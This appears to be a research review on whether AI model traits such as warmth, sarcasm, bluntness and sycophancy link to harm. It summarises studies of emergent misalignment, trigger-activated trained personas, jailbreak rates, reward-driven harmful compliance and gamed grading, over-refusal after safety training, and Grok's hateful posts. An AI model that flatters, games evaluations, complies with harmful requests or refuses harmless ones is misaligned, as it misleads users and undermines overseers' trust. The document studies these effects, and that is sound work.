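Training for sarcasm had the most striking side effect. The sarcastic model scored 140 points above the original on the misalignment constitution, compared with 115 for the model trained to be misaligned. The misaligned model also scored 52 points above the original for sarcasm. The researchers conclude that training a model in an apparently harmless style can also make its behaviour harmful. If so, this would support the flattery hypothesis, because it would mean that a sharp manner and bad values are linked.

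But the printed examples suggest another explanation, which is that the judge model misread sarcasm. In one, an AI that runs a city's traffic has to decide whether to hide its growing powers from officials. The sarcastic model replied that nothing says "ethical governance" like secretly becoming a traffic dictator. Most people would read this as an objection to hiding the powers, but the judge model interpreted it as support for deceiving the officials, with some pleasure in the idea. In another, the sarcastic model mocked a plan to sabotage a software update by asking what could possibly go wrong, and the judge concluded that it was recommending sabotage.

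So part of the 140 points may come from judges that don't understand irony. The scoring could make this worse, because the sarcastic and misaligned models scored highly on this constitution, so their judgements counted about twice as much as the original model's. The researchers recognise that misaligned models may be poor judges and suggest giving every judge equal weight on constitutions like this one.

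When the researchers only prompted Qwen to be sarcastic, rather than training it, the link with misalignment disappeared. They explain that judges saw the prompted sarcasm as an obvious performance, with mock enthusiasm and exaggeration. This fits the idea that jokes did less damage to the score when judges could recognise them more easily, though training may also have changed the model's values in a way that the prompt did not.

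There may still be a real connection between sarcasm and misalignment. The misalignment constitution rewards replies that discourage empathy and encourage cynicism, and sarcasm can do both. The researchers also tested versions of a larger Qwen model that others had made broadly harmful by fine-tuning them on bad medical, risky financial or dangerous sports advice. These versions scored higher for sarcasm than the original model, although nobody had trained them to be sarcastic.

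*Context Awareness* suggests that the connection depends on the model. Its experiments further fine-tuned the same 11 characters on data known to cause emergent misalignment. In Qwen 2.5 7B, every character, including the sarcastic and sycophantic ones, gave fewer seriously misaligned replies than a model without character training. In Llama 3.1 8B, most characters also reduced misalignment, but the sarcastic one made it much worse. Sarcasm therefore gave some protection in Qwen, even though Qwen's sarcastic character looked so misaligned to the judges.

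Sarcasm is a poor substitute for candour. A sarcastic assistant might call the café owner's money-losing plan bold, and an owner who missed the sarcasm would take this as praise.

### When love and goodness clash

Training Qwen on the loving constitution lowered its goodness score, and training it on the goodness constitution lowered its loving score. Goodness sounds like harmlessness, so these results could look like evidence of a trade-off between warmth and safety.

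The goodness constitution doesn't support that reading. According to its first line, replies should be direct and honest even when the truth is hard to hear, and being likeable is not the same as having good character. According to the next two lines, the model should not take a middle position just to seem balanced, and should clearly disagree with mistaken or unethical views. Most of the other lines concern the welfare of humanity, including avoiding harm to it. The constitution therefore groups candour with harmlessness and contrasts both with warmth.

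Training for goodness may have lowered the loving score because judges using the loving constitution are instructed to prefer replies without harshness or judgement. A frank reply about the rent could lose points for seeming harsh or judgemental, even if it were friendly. This would be a real drawback, though one of tone, for a developer who wants a gentle model.

The fall in goodness after loving training is harder to interpret, because training on any of the other ten constitutions lowered goodness, even the mathematical and poetic ones. The researchers suggest that Qwen's original post-training had already made it about as good as it could easily get, so most further changes made it worse. This would also explain why goodness training gained only 15 points. Loving training may therefore have reduced goodness just by changing the model, rather than because warmth conflicts with honesty.

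The overall goodness score also can't show whether candour rose or fell. Only the first three of the 15 lines deal with candour directly, so a model could become more candid but lose points on the other lines. EigenBench collects a judgement for each line, so researchers could score candour and harm avoidance separately and see whether they rise and fall together.

The researchers also trained Qwen to be loving, sarcastic or misaligned, then gave each version a prompt for one of the same three characters. Training accounted for 95% of the differences in score on the loving constitution, and the prompt for 5%. On the misalignment constitution, the prompt accounted for 57%, and a loving prompt undid most of the misaligned and sarcastic behaviour. In this small model, trained kindness was much more stable than trained malice, perhaps because the original post-training had already favoured kindness.

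### What happened to sycophancy

The sycophancy scores could have tested the hypothesis most directly. If kindness leads to flattery, the loving model should have scored well above the original on the sycophancy constitution, and if candour protects against flattery, the goodness model should have scored below it. The researchers mention that loving training could make a model more sycophantic, but only as an example of a side effect that a single test would miss. The only sycophancy result they discuss is the 241-point gain from training on sycophancy itself.

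The study's prompts weren't well suited to the question either. All of them came from AIRiskDilemmas, a collection of moral dilemmas written by a language model, many of them about whether an AI should deceive its developers or help another AI break the rules. Few people ask an assistant about this, and these dilemmas often include no user with an opinion to flatter. The responses can still contain gushing praise, but they give little chance to detect a model abandoning a correct answer. The study also used only one small model for the main comparison, and only models as judges. The main text and the appendix are inconsistent about whether the trained characters had been through both DPO and introspection or only DPO.

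*Persona Cartography* (Baines, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It used a modified version of Open Character Training to raise or lower each of the Big Five traits in models. The teacher model wrote both answers in each DPO pair, one high in the trait and one low, which made it easier to change one trait without changing the others.

Making Llama 3.1 8B less agreeable made it comply with harmful requests more often. Making it more agreeable made jailbreaks succeed less often, but also made it refuse more harmless requests. This supports the second premise of the hypothesis, that caring about others and being accommodating go together in a model. By contrast, the warmth fine-tuning of Ibrahim and colleagues barely changed refusals of harmful requests.

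Baines and colleagues defined agreeableness to include altruism, trust and compliance. Altruism may have made the model safer while compliance had no effect or even made it less safe. Their adapters can be added together and scaled, so a developer could in principle strengthen altruism and weaken compliance. But the team trained agreeableness as a whole and did not test its parts.

They also measured how often Llama apologised when a user wrongly told it that it had made a mistake. The agreeable adapter changed this rate, but a control adapter changed it almost as much. The control's constitution told the model not to vary on any of the five traits. The training process itself therefore seems to affect sycophancy, whatever character developers are aiming for. Without a control like this, researchers could easily attribute flattery to a kind constitution when it would have appeared anyway.

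The drawbacks of agreeableness also shrank when the team combined it with conscientiousness. With both adapters, Llama complied with fewer harmful requests and refused only a few more harmless ones. A developer who sees a trade-off when changing one trait may be able to avoid much of it by changing two.

### Training evil and sycophancy separately

If harmlessness and sycophancy rise together, a model trained to be sycophantic might also become harder to misuse. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B on replies from an evil character, a sycophantic one, or one that confidently made things up. GPT-5 wrote 6,000 replies per character on each of three subjects: health, careers and car maintenance. All three characters carried over to subjects outside their training, and the sycophantic one did so more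 strongly than the evil one.

The team then gave the models 100 malicious instructions, using prompts designed to appeal to each trained character. The table shows how often the models gave harmful help that someone could act on.

| | Evil | Sycophantic | Invents facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 76% | 56% | 72% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, original | 0% | 0% | 0% |
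| Qwen 2.5 14B, trained | 81% | 45% | 81% |

The sycophantic models became far less harmless, though the evil models declined more. If flattery and safety went together, one would expect the sycophantic models to have become more harmless.

The table doesn't show how much of the damage came from sycophancy. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the new data are harmless, and Su and colleagues did not run this test on models fine-tuned in the same way on ordinary, helpful replies. Rates were also high for the character that invented facts, even though it had no reason to want harm, which suggests that much of the damage came from fine-tuning itself.

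A second experiment gives better evidence that the traits can occur separately. The team trained models to adopt a character only when a trigger word or phrase appeared in the prompt, using 500 examples with the trigger and 500 ordinary ones without it. When the trigger appeared, the trained trait rose sharply and the other two stayed low. The models could therefore become evil without becoming flatterers, and vice versa. Without the trigger, they behaved much as before and still refused 92% to 97% of malicious requests.

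### Whether a good character lasts

Even if a developer trains a model to be kind and candid, later training might reward something else, as happened when OpenAI added users' thumbs-up ratings to GPT-4o's reward. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) studied what happens when later training rewards a model for breaking its constitution.

Researchers trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on a constitution with five rules. Three were to be honest, to avoid harm and never to game an evaluation. The other two were arbitrary preferences, for certain cheeses and for America, which made it easy to check whether the model had learned the document. They trained the model first on documents about the constitution, then on good answers, and finally by reinforcement learning with a judge that rewarded following the rules. Afterwards, the model almost always chose the listed cheeses.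 Its rate of lying on an honesty test fell during the first two stages but returned close to its original level after the third.

The team then rewarded the model for answering harmful requests that were disguised in a particular way. Without character training, the share of harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps. With character training, it was 60% after 60 steps, but by 120 steps the two shares were about equal. Continuing to reward the model for following the constitution on other prompts slowed the change further, to 65% after 120 steps, but didn't stop it. A model that had never learned the rule against harm changed about as slowly, so the delay did not come from that rule.

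Character training changed how the model reasoned about its harmful answers. In 92% of them, its written reasoning included an argument that the rules didn't apply to the case, compared with 34% for the model without character training. A model trained never to flatter might similarly classify "Go for it!" as encouragement rather than flattery.

Part of the character survived. After this training, the model without a constitution lied more on the honesty test, while the character-trained versions hardly changed. In a separate experiment, the team rewarded models for cheating on programming tasks. The character-trained models also learned to cheat on those tasks, but on simple writing tasks they gamed the grading only about half as often as the original model.

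Khursheed and colleagues used one 20-billion-parameter model and deliberately extreme rewards, none of them for flattery. But if flattery behaves like the habits they studied, a constitution would help keep a model candid while later training rewards other things, and would mostly delay flattery if that training rewarded users' approval.

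## Does training a model to be rude make it harmful?

If bluntness and malice go together, training a model to be blunt should also make it more malicious. This is easier to test than the original hypothesis because researchers can fine-tune one copy of a model on rude answers and another on polite answers to the same questions, then compare them.

### Rudeness as evidence about the speaker

On the persona selection account, every training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model writes as a courteous professional 90% of the time, a gruff mentor who means well 8% of the time, and a bully 2% of the time. Developers then train it to swear while describing volcanoes. The mentor and the bully are about equally likely to write like that, and both are much more likely to do so than the professional. Training therefore shrinks the professional's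 share but leaves the mentor about four times as likely as the bully, so the bully's share rises from 2% towards 20%.

The result changes if the training answers resemble the harsh and candid reply about the café. That reply insults the owner, but it also compares the sales with the rent, which a bully might not bother to do. If the mentor is 20 times as likely as the professional to write each answer, and the bully 10 times as likely, the bully's share rises to 7% after one answer but falls below 1% after five. Networks don't learn this neatly, but the example suggests that rude training data is most dangerous when nothing in it separates rude people who care about the user from rude people who don't.

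Blunt answers without insults should have less effect. A courteous professional might also write "Your sales don't cover the rent. Keep your job."

### Harm without rudeness

Experiments with insecure code show that a model can become malicious without any rude training data. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on answers that contained only code, with no comments or explanations. The model then gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It had given none before fine-tuning. For the newer GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%.

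Their controls suggest that the speaker's apparent intent matters. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not become broadly misaligned. Neither did models fine-tuned on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security.

The association seems to come from pretraining. The team also fine-tuned a base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and it gave misaligned answers more often than its post-trained version did. They warn that the exact rates are unreliable because some answers mixed hostile text with the insecure code the model had learned to write.

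Bad advice has a similar effect. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Some answers were cartoonishly wrong, while others were technical and only subtly wrong. The subtle ones caused slightly more misalignment, and correct answers to the same questions caused none.

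The effect is not universal. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o, but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models.

### Villains, sarcasm and scathing reviews

Wang and colleagues then looked for what had changed inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder to split its activity into 2.1 million features, and picked out 1,000 that had become more active after training on bad advice. They steered the model with each of these to find the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

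The strongest feature, called "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. The team's explanation is that training on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, along with their other habits. This is close to the persona selection account.

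Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, and one responds to scathing reviews full of words such as "pathetic" and "dreadful". This is some of the best evidence for a package, because harsh critics are blunt and the feature for them also makes GPT-4o more misaligned. But the sarcasm features respond to people who recommend terrible ideas without meaning them, which isn't plain speaking. The review feature responds to contempt as well as criticism, and a reviewer can call a film too long without calling it pathetic. The team also selected these features because they caused misalignment, so we can't tell from the list how many other features for blunt speech are harmless.

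The change was easy to reverse. Fine-tuning the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code cut its misalignment to 0.1%, and 120 examples of correct health advice cut it to 0.5%. Wang and colleagues do not claim that every kind of misalignment would be as easy to reverse.

### Swearing while being helpful

To isolate the effect of tone, researchers need answers that differ in tone but not in content. *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, a 2025 study posted on the forum LessWrong, came close to this. It used Llama 3.1 8B to describe subjects taken from Wikipedia titles, then used another model to add swearing without changing the facts. Two models checked each answer and rejected any that were hostile to the reader, leaving about 2,000. The study fine-tuned one copy of Llama on the profane answers and a control copy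 on the original ones, then tested both copies with the questions that Betley and colleagues had used.

The judge model gave some harmless answers low scores because they contained swearing. When the user said they were bored, the profane model swore heavily and offered to talk about the Svalbard seed vault. The judge gave this answer 10 out of 100 for alignment. A replacement judge, told that swearing was acceptable, still penalised some harmless answers.

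The author then read the 75 answers with the worst scores and found 10 clearly malicious and 2 selfish, so most of the apparent misalignment was a false alarm. But the control model gave no malicious answers. These were the worst answers, so 10 in 75 is not the overall rate. The author did nearly all the marking, and the study used only one small model.

The profane model's personality changed in other ways. It insulted a bored user, although the checks had removed insults to the reader from its training data. When offered a wish, it once answered as a man demanding help to find a woman who had left him. The author concluded that the answers all fitted the type of person who swears a lot. The persona account predicts this when the data don't distinguish a gruff mentor from a bully. However, the users in the training data had made no mistakes, so the model had learned to swear but not to correct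 anyone.

Judges' biases are a particular problem in studies of tone. Kaplan (2026) argues in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that a judge's biases cancel out when it rates a model before and after a change, as long as they stay the same. But a bias against swearing does not cancel out if the model swears only after training. Asking the judge what a user would lose by following the model's advice might work better than asking how aligned an answer sounds.

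### Crude, or merely strange?

Fine-tuning on harmless data can cause some misalignment even when the data contains no hostility. In *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, Bostock (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano on 200 correct answers about excrement, such as "Dog poo" in reply to a question about what one might find on a pavement. The model then occasionally gave harmful answers, such as encouraging a user to mix household cleaning products. These answers were rare, but more frequent than those from a control model trained on ordinary answers to the same questions.

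Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests for *Position*, a paper calling for stronger evidence in this field. They counted 47 misaligned answers out of 1,039 (4.5%) after training on crude answers, and 54 out of 918 (5.9%) after training on aesthetic preferences. They compare these rates with the 4.0% that other researchers found after training on insecure code. Some of the misalignment may come from fine-tuning itself. Owain Evans, one of the researchers behind the insecure code experiments, commented on Bostock's post that even benign data can produce 1–2% misaligned answers on these questions.

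Commenters on the post offered two explanations. One was that people who answer "dog poo" are more likely than average to misbehave in other ways. The other was that the model has learned how chat assistants normally talk, and training it on answers that don't fit moves it towards the "evil ChatGPT" that people try to bring out with jailbreaks. If the second is right, rudeness matters because it is unusual for an assistant, and training on other unusual behaviour might be just as harmful.

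Two informal experiments suggest that strangeness alone does not explain the misalignment. Bostock's crude answers were harder for the model to predict than the control answers, with a starting loss (a measure of prediction error) of about 6 against 3, so they probably changed the model more. A reader then rewrote the crude answers in mystical language, in which forest droppings and the person who sees them are "one nature expressing itself". This version had a higher starting loss, about 7, but caused less misalignment.

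Training can also make a model harmful when the speaker is neither strange nor hostile. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) fine-tuned models on answers that were appropriate in their original setting, then tested them in settings where the same behaviour was inappropriate. The rate of misaligned answers about gender equality rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29–51%. A blunt assistant could similarly learn to say "Keep your job", which is good advice for the café owner, and then say it to someone whose employer is abusing them.

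### Who is being rude?

Whether hostile words in the training data make a model hostile seems to depend on who wrote them, the user or the assistant. Cheung and Yang fine-tuned four models on 1,431 conversations in which the users were disagreeable. Jailbreaks then succeeded less often against all four, with the success rate falling from 94% to 51% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 60% to 43% for Mistral 7B. Training on a standard collection of empathetic conversations made jailbreaks more successful against three of the four, and the rate for Qwen2.5 7B rose from 40% to 75%.

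The fall in Llama may be exaggerated, because Cheung and Yang chose disagreeable users after comparing ten personality types on that same model and test. The falls in Qwen and SmolLM3 were only 4 and 2 points. These results also concern jailbreaks rather than unprovoked malice. Even so, a model can learn from hostile conversations without becoming easier to misuse, if the hostility comes from the user.

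The result is different when the assistant itself is disagreeable. In *Persona Cartography*, a less agreeable Llama complied with more harmful requests, but it had also learned to care less about people.

Training on callous attitudes produces the clearest harm. In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned leading models on psychological questionnaires to express Dark Triad traits. Training on as few as 36 questionnaire items made the models resemble antisocial people on other tests, including in their moral judgements. The team had also tested 318 people and found that the three traits were connected mainly by inappropriate emotional reactions to others, such as pleasure at their suffering. A person can be very direct without having such reactions.

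### Harmful models that flatter

If malicious characters are blunt, a model that becomes malicious should flatter less. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured both kinds of behaviour. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, and tested them on subjects outside their training. For each behaviour, they calculated:

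shift = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A model that went from 20% to 60% would have a shift of 0.5. The table shows the averages over the datasets.

| Model | Abusive content | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.644 | 0.438 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.311 | 0.127 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.191 | 0.173 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.178 | 0.223 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.173 | 0.116 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.162 | 0.005 |
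| Gemma 4 31B | 0.046 | 0.011 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Abuse and sycophancy both rose clearly in five of the eight models, and average sycophancy did not fall in any of the eight. Control models trained on good answers to the same prompts hardly changed, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the increase.

One of the 13 datasets, which trained models to flatter, shifted the other behaviours by an average of 0.33, more than twice as much as bad financial advice did. Training a model in either flattery or malice therefore seems to increase the other, at least when the training data is deliberately bad.

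There are some reasons to be cautious about these results. AI judges scored the answers and marked sycophancy by comparing each answer with a reference, so a model that had learned to say false things might look sycophantic without deferring to anyone. Ministral also lost nearly 7 points on tests of ability. The two newest models changed least, but for Qwen3.8 this may be because its unusual design left much of the network outside the fine-tuning.

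*(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* found the same combination of broad misalignment and sycophancy in many models that developers had trained to comply with every request. The researchers reproduced many of these problems by training models not to refuse. Betley and colleagues, by contrast, had found that models trained to accept harmful requests did not become broadly misaligned. Neither study found that making a model less harmless made it more candid.

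### Grok in July 2025

Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is the best-known case of a chatbot that turned hateful after its developer told it to be blunt. On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Hitler on the social network X and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were more likely to spread online hate, according to ARY News' *xAI apologizes for Grok's offensive posts*. xAI apologised four days later.

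xAI said the cause of Grok's antisemitic posts was "independent of the underlying language model" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*). An update had accidentally added old instructions to Grok's prompt. xAI said the instructions were live for 16 hours (Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*).

xAI experimented with the instructions and blamed three lines, which Willison (2025) reproduces on his blog. One told Grok to tell it like it is and be "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering. The third told it to reply like a human and keep the reply engaging.

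According to the rest of the statement, also quoted by Willison, these lines led Grok to set aside its core values to be engaging, and to reinforce hate speech already in the thread. xAI particularly blamed the line about tone and context for making Grok follow earlier posts when it should have answered responsibly or refused. Grok therefore failed partly by going along with hateful users, much as a flatterer goes along with the café owner.

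The episode is weak evidence that bluntness causes malice, because only one of the three lines was about bluntness, and that line also named a group to offend. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI had also updated Grok's public instructions only days earlier, over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Separating these causes would require comparing Grok's answers to the same posts with each line added alone. The episode also cannot show what training on blunt answers would do, because the lines changed only the prompt.

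### Directness, contempt or a hostile speaker?

Training data that seems to come from a hostile or careless speaker is most strongly linked to harm. It can make a model malicious even when the answers contain no rude words, and training on the same insecure code does far less harm when the user in the data has asked for it. Contempt probably matters because it is good evidence of such a speaker. Swearing is weaker evidence, and the one small experiment that isolated it found a few malicious answers and many that were wrongly flagged as malicious.

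There is little sign that directness alone does harm. Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to be cold and direct, and these models stayed about as accurate as the originals or became more accurate, although the team was not looking for malice. A better test would be to train three copies of a model to correct the same mistaken users, one courteously, one bluntly and one with insults. If the blunt copy became no more malicious than the courteous one, that would show that a model can be trained to be blunt without also becoming more malicious.

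Researchers should run that test with the model's written reasoning switched off as well as on. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5 9B on medical advice. With reasoning on, the model's answers seemed unaffected even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, the model got steadily worse as the harmful share grew.

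## Methods that reward disagreement, and what they cost

The fourth premise is that training cannot separate candour from malice, or kindness from flattery, without giving up too much else. The obvious test is to train sycophancy out of a model and see whether it becomes more willing to help people cause harm. But a model can stop flattering people by becoming stubborn. If the café owner answers the assistant's objection with a lease showing that the rent is $2,000 a month, not $4,000, the assistant should change its mind about the rent. It should not do so if the owner only says "I really think it'll work".

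Whether a model can tell these cases apart depends on what its training rewards. Researchers have tried rewarding models for disagreement itself, for giving the answer that the evidence supports, and for giving the same answer whether or not the user states an opinion.

### Training a model to stand its ground

The simplest approach is to give a model examples in which a user objects and the right reply is to hold firm. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tried this on four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. They used questions about common misconceptions, obscure facts, claims to be checked and numerical problems. When a model answered correctly, they pushed back without evidence: "I think the answer is" something else, "Are you sure?" When it answered wrongly, they gave it a reference note supporting the right answer. This produced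 two rates:

yielding = share of correct answers the model abandoned under pressure

updating = share of wrong answers the model corrected after seeing evidence

Before any extra training, three of the models yielded between 50% and 74% of the time on average, and Qwen3 8B yielded 17%. All four updated between 54% and 64% of the time. They updated less often when the same note was presented as the user's own opinion, which is not what we would expect from a flatterer.

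The team then trained each model with DPO. For a prompt x that contains the user's objection, let y⁺ be a reply that keeps the correct answer and y⁻ one that gives in. With π for the model in training, π₀ for the original model and σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u)), DPO minimises:

−log σ( β [ log π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ] )

The loss falls as the model comes to favour the firm reply over the yielding one more than it did originally.

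In all of these pairs the user is wrong, so a model that never changed its answer would do very well. Llama 3.1 8B moved towards this on the fact-checking questions, where its yielding rate fell by 32.9 percentage points but its updating rate fell by 53.7. On obscure facts, however, the same model yielded less (by 41.9 points) and updated more (by 9.6). Qwen3 already resisted pressure well before the training, and it yielded more on all four datasets afterwards.

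Supervised fine-tuning can cause the same problem. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) took 1,000 questions that models had answered wrongly and had the user tentatively suggest the correct answer. Models fine-tuned on anti-sycophancy data accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of these suggestions. Some of the rejections may have been reasonable because the user gave no evidence, so Ma and colleagues' reference notes make a fairer test.

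They also trained the models on both kinds of example at once, rewarding them for holding firm under pressure and for updating on evidence. Both abilities improved in 9 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. On fact-checking, the rate at which Llama 3.1 yielded to pressure fell by 26.4 points from before training, and it updated on evidence slightly more often.

Ma and colleagues emphasise the seven failures and offer shared neurons as an explanation. On the misconceptions dataset, 32 to 45 of the 50 neurons that contributed most to yielding were also among the 50 that contributed most to updating. This overlap may make the behaviours harder to separate, but the nine successes show that it can be done. Much of the stubbornness came from training data in which the user was never right.

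### Rewarding what the evidence supports

One remedy is to balance the training data. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) describes a DPO dataset that uses every trivia question twice. In one version the user believes a wrong answer and the preferred reply corrects it, and in the other the user believes the right answer and the preferred reply agrees. A model cannot do well on both versions by always disagreeing, so its reply has to depend on whether the user is right.

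*Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar contrast into reinforcement learning. Each of its 800 groups of prompts contains a question, an opinion about it, a passage of evidence for the opinion and another against it. The model first answers with each passage separately, without pressure, to set a baseline for each. Other prompts then add someone who claims authority and asserts the opinion, at three levels of insistence. The authority and the evidence agree in half of these pressured prompts and conflict in the other half.

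Training starts with supervised fine-tuning on the baseline answers. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model writes four replies to each prompt, and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. For factual questions the score is:

R = αR_q + βR_c + γR_p + εR_pos − δR_g

A separate language model calculates the terms by estimating whether one text follows from another or contradicts it. To see what each term contributed, the team removed them one at a time when training Llama 3.1 8B:

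| Term | What it measures | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|
| R_p, pressure resistance | The reply doesn't contradict the baseline | Conflict between answers under low and high pressure rose from 0.03 to 0.15 |
| R_c, fidelity to the evidence | The reply follows from the baseline | Match with the baseline fell from 0.18 to 0.09 |
| R_pos, position | The reply takes the evidence's side against the authority | Contrast between answers to opposite evidence fell from 0.42 to 0.24 |
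| R_g, agreement (subtracted) | The reply hedges or endorses the asserted opinion | Hedging and endorsement rose from 0 to 0.29 |
| R_q, correctness | The reply follows from the baseline, in mathematics and physics only | Match with the baseline fell from 0.18 to 0.15 |

Removing a term mainly harmed the behaviour that term was meant to control, which suggests that agreeing less and following the evidence are at least partly separate skills.

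The agreement term is flawed because it penalises endorsing the authority's opinion even when the evidence supports that opinion, whereas the penalty that Shapira and colleagues derived applies only to false beliefs. The other terms seem to have compensated for this. When the authority and the evidence agreed, Llama 3.1 kept its baseline stance on 97.3% of opinion questions after training, up from 94.1%, so it had not started contradicting people needlessly.

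The model also did better on an outside benchmark that used forms of pressure absent from its training. When the user suggested a wrong answer, Llama 3.1's sycophancy rate fell from 71.5% to 55.0%, which is still high, and four other models improved by similar amounts. The training also reduced excessive validation and indirectness in personal advice by 11 to 18 points, but it did not help the models question how a user had framed a problem or take a stand on moral matters. A model trained this way might give the café owner less gushing praise but still not ask whether resigning on Friday is a good idea.

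The outside benchmark deserves more weight than the team's own measures, which contain some puzzling figures. Llama 3.1's four scores after training are identical, to four decimal places, for factual and opinion questions. One intermediate score is negative, although the team defines it as an average of probabilities. The main tests also included no harmful requests, so they can't show whether the models stayed harmless.

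### Paying for correct answers in a debate

Telling a model that only correctness counts would be cheaper than training it. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tried this in debates between models, using various combinations of GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Three models answered a question, read one another's answers and reasoning, and revised their own answers over two rounds. The majority answer then became the final answer.

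On common-sense questions, every combination of models did worse after debating than it would have by voting at the start. Results on other questions were mixed. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, a group with one of each model gained 5.6 points, while one Llama with two Mistrals lost 12. Models switched from right answers to wrong ones more often than from wrong to right.

Wynn and colleagues suspected sycophancy towards the other models. Political scientists have found that people answer factual questions with less partisan bias when they are paid for accuracy, so the team put a payoff in the prompt. For an answer X and a true answer Y, each model would receive:

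p = 1 if X = Y, and 0 otherwise

Instructing the model to maximise its total payoff did not significantly reduce switches from right to wrong answers, and in many cases the model made more of them.

The payoff was only described in the prompt and never changed the models' weights, so the experiment is weak evidence about what happens when training rewards correctness. The instruction also gave the models no new information about which answer was right. They were most likely to abandon a correct answer when neither of the others shared it, and even a model trying to be correct might sensibly defer to two others that disagree with it. The result is still evidence against the idea that models flatter only because nobody has told them to care about accuracy.

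### The same answer with and without the user's opinion

Consistency training doesn't require developers to know the right answer, because they can use the model's own reply to a neutral question as the training target. For example, if an assistant points out a problem with the rent when asked neutrally about a café plan, it should also do so when the owner adds that they have already told all their friends.

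Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, a Google DeepMind study, applied this to both problems in its title. Each training example has a clean prompt and a wrapped one. For sycophancy, the wrapper is a remark in which the user favours a wrong answer. For jailbreaks, it is a trick such as asking the model to play a genius who never refuses. They compared two ways of training:

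- Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) works on the text. The original model answers the clean prompt, and supervised fine-tuning then teaches the model to give that answer, y₀, to the wrapped prompt. It minimises −log π(y₀ | wrapped prompt).
- Activation consistency training (ACT) works on the model's internal activity. It minimises the average of ‖h(wrapped) − h₀(clean)‖² over all layers, where h is the activation in the model being trained and h₀ the activation in the original. It compares only the closing stretch of text that both prompts share.

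For the jailbreak training, the team kept only requests that the model refused when asked directly but answered when they were wrapped in a jailbreak prompt. Without this filter, consistency training could have taught the model to be consistently unsafe.

The table shows the results of BCT. The jailbreak figures come from the ClearHarm test, and the last column covers harmless requests written to look harmful.

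| Model | Chose the user's wrong answer | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 51.1% → 38.3% | 54.4% → 2.1% | 95.2% → 92.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 29.6% → 20.0% | 71.3% → 3.5% | 93.3% → 90.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 37.9% → 26.0% | 88.8% → 33.7% | 98.1% → 92.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 32.2% → 20.5% | 76.4% → 11.0% | 97.1% → 89.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.0% → 10.8% | 67.8% → 2.9% | 98.1% → 73.1% |

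ACT reduced sycophancy about as well as BCT, but stopped fewer jailbreaks. Neither method harmed the models' general knowledge much in the sycophancy experiments. The main drawback was over-refusal, especially in Gemini. Part of the over-refusal came from how the team chose the final model, since gentler settings kept the model more helpful but somewhat less safe.

These results come close to refuting the fourth premise, but the sycophancy and jailbreak columns come from different copies of each model. The team did not report whether the copy trained against sycophancy still refused harmful requests, or whether the one trained against jailbreaks flattered people. The experiments do show that the same training method can address each problem. Nothing in the two objectives conflicts, since both teach the model to ignore a remark that shouldn't affect its answer.

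The replies to jailbreaks also show that a harmless model can refuse in more than one tone. When asked to play a cocky expert and explain how to make a drug ingredient, the BCT version of Gemini refused in stiff, formal language. The ACT version kept up the cocky persona but still withheld the instructions.

BCT could teach a model to ignore users who are right. Suppose a model wrongly prefers answer A and the user correctly suggests B. Consistency training doesn't teach the model to reconsider, because the target is the answer it would have given without the suggestion. The team trained and tested only on wrong suggestions. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that their models might learn to ignore too much.

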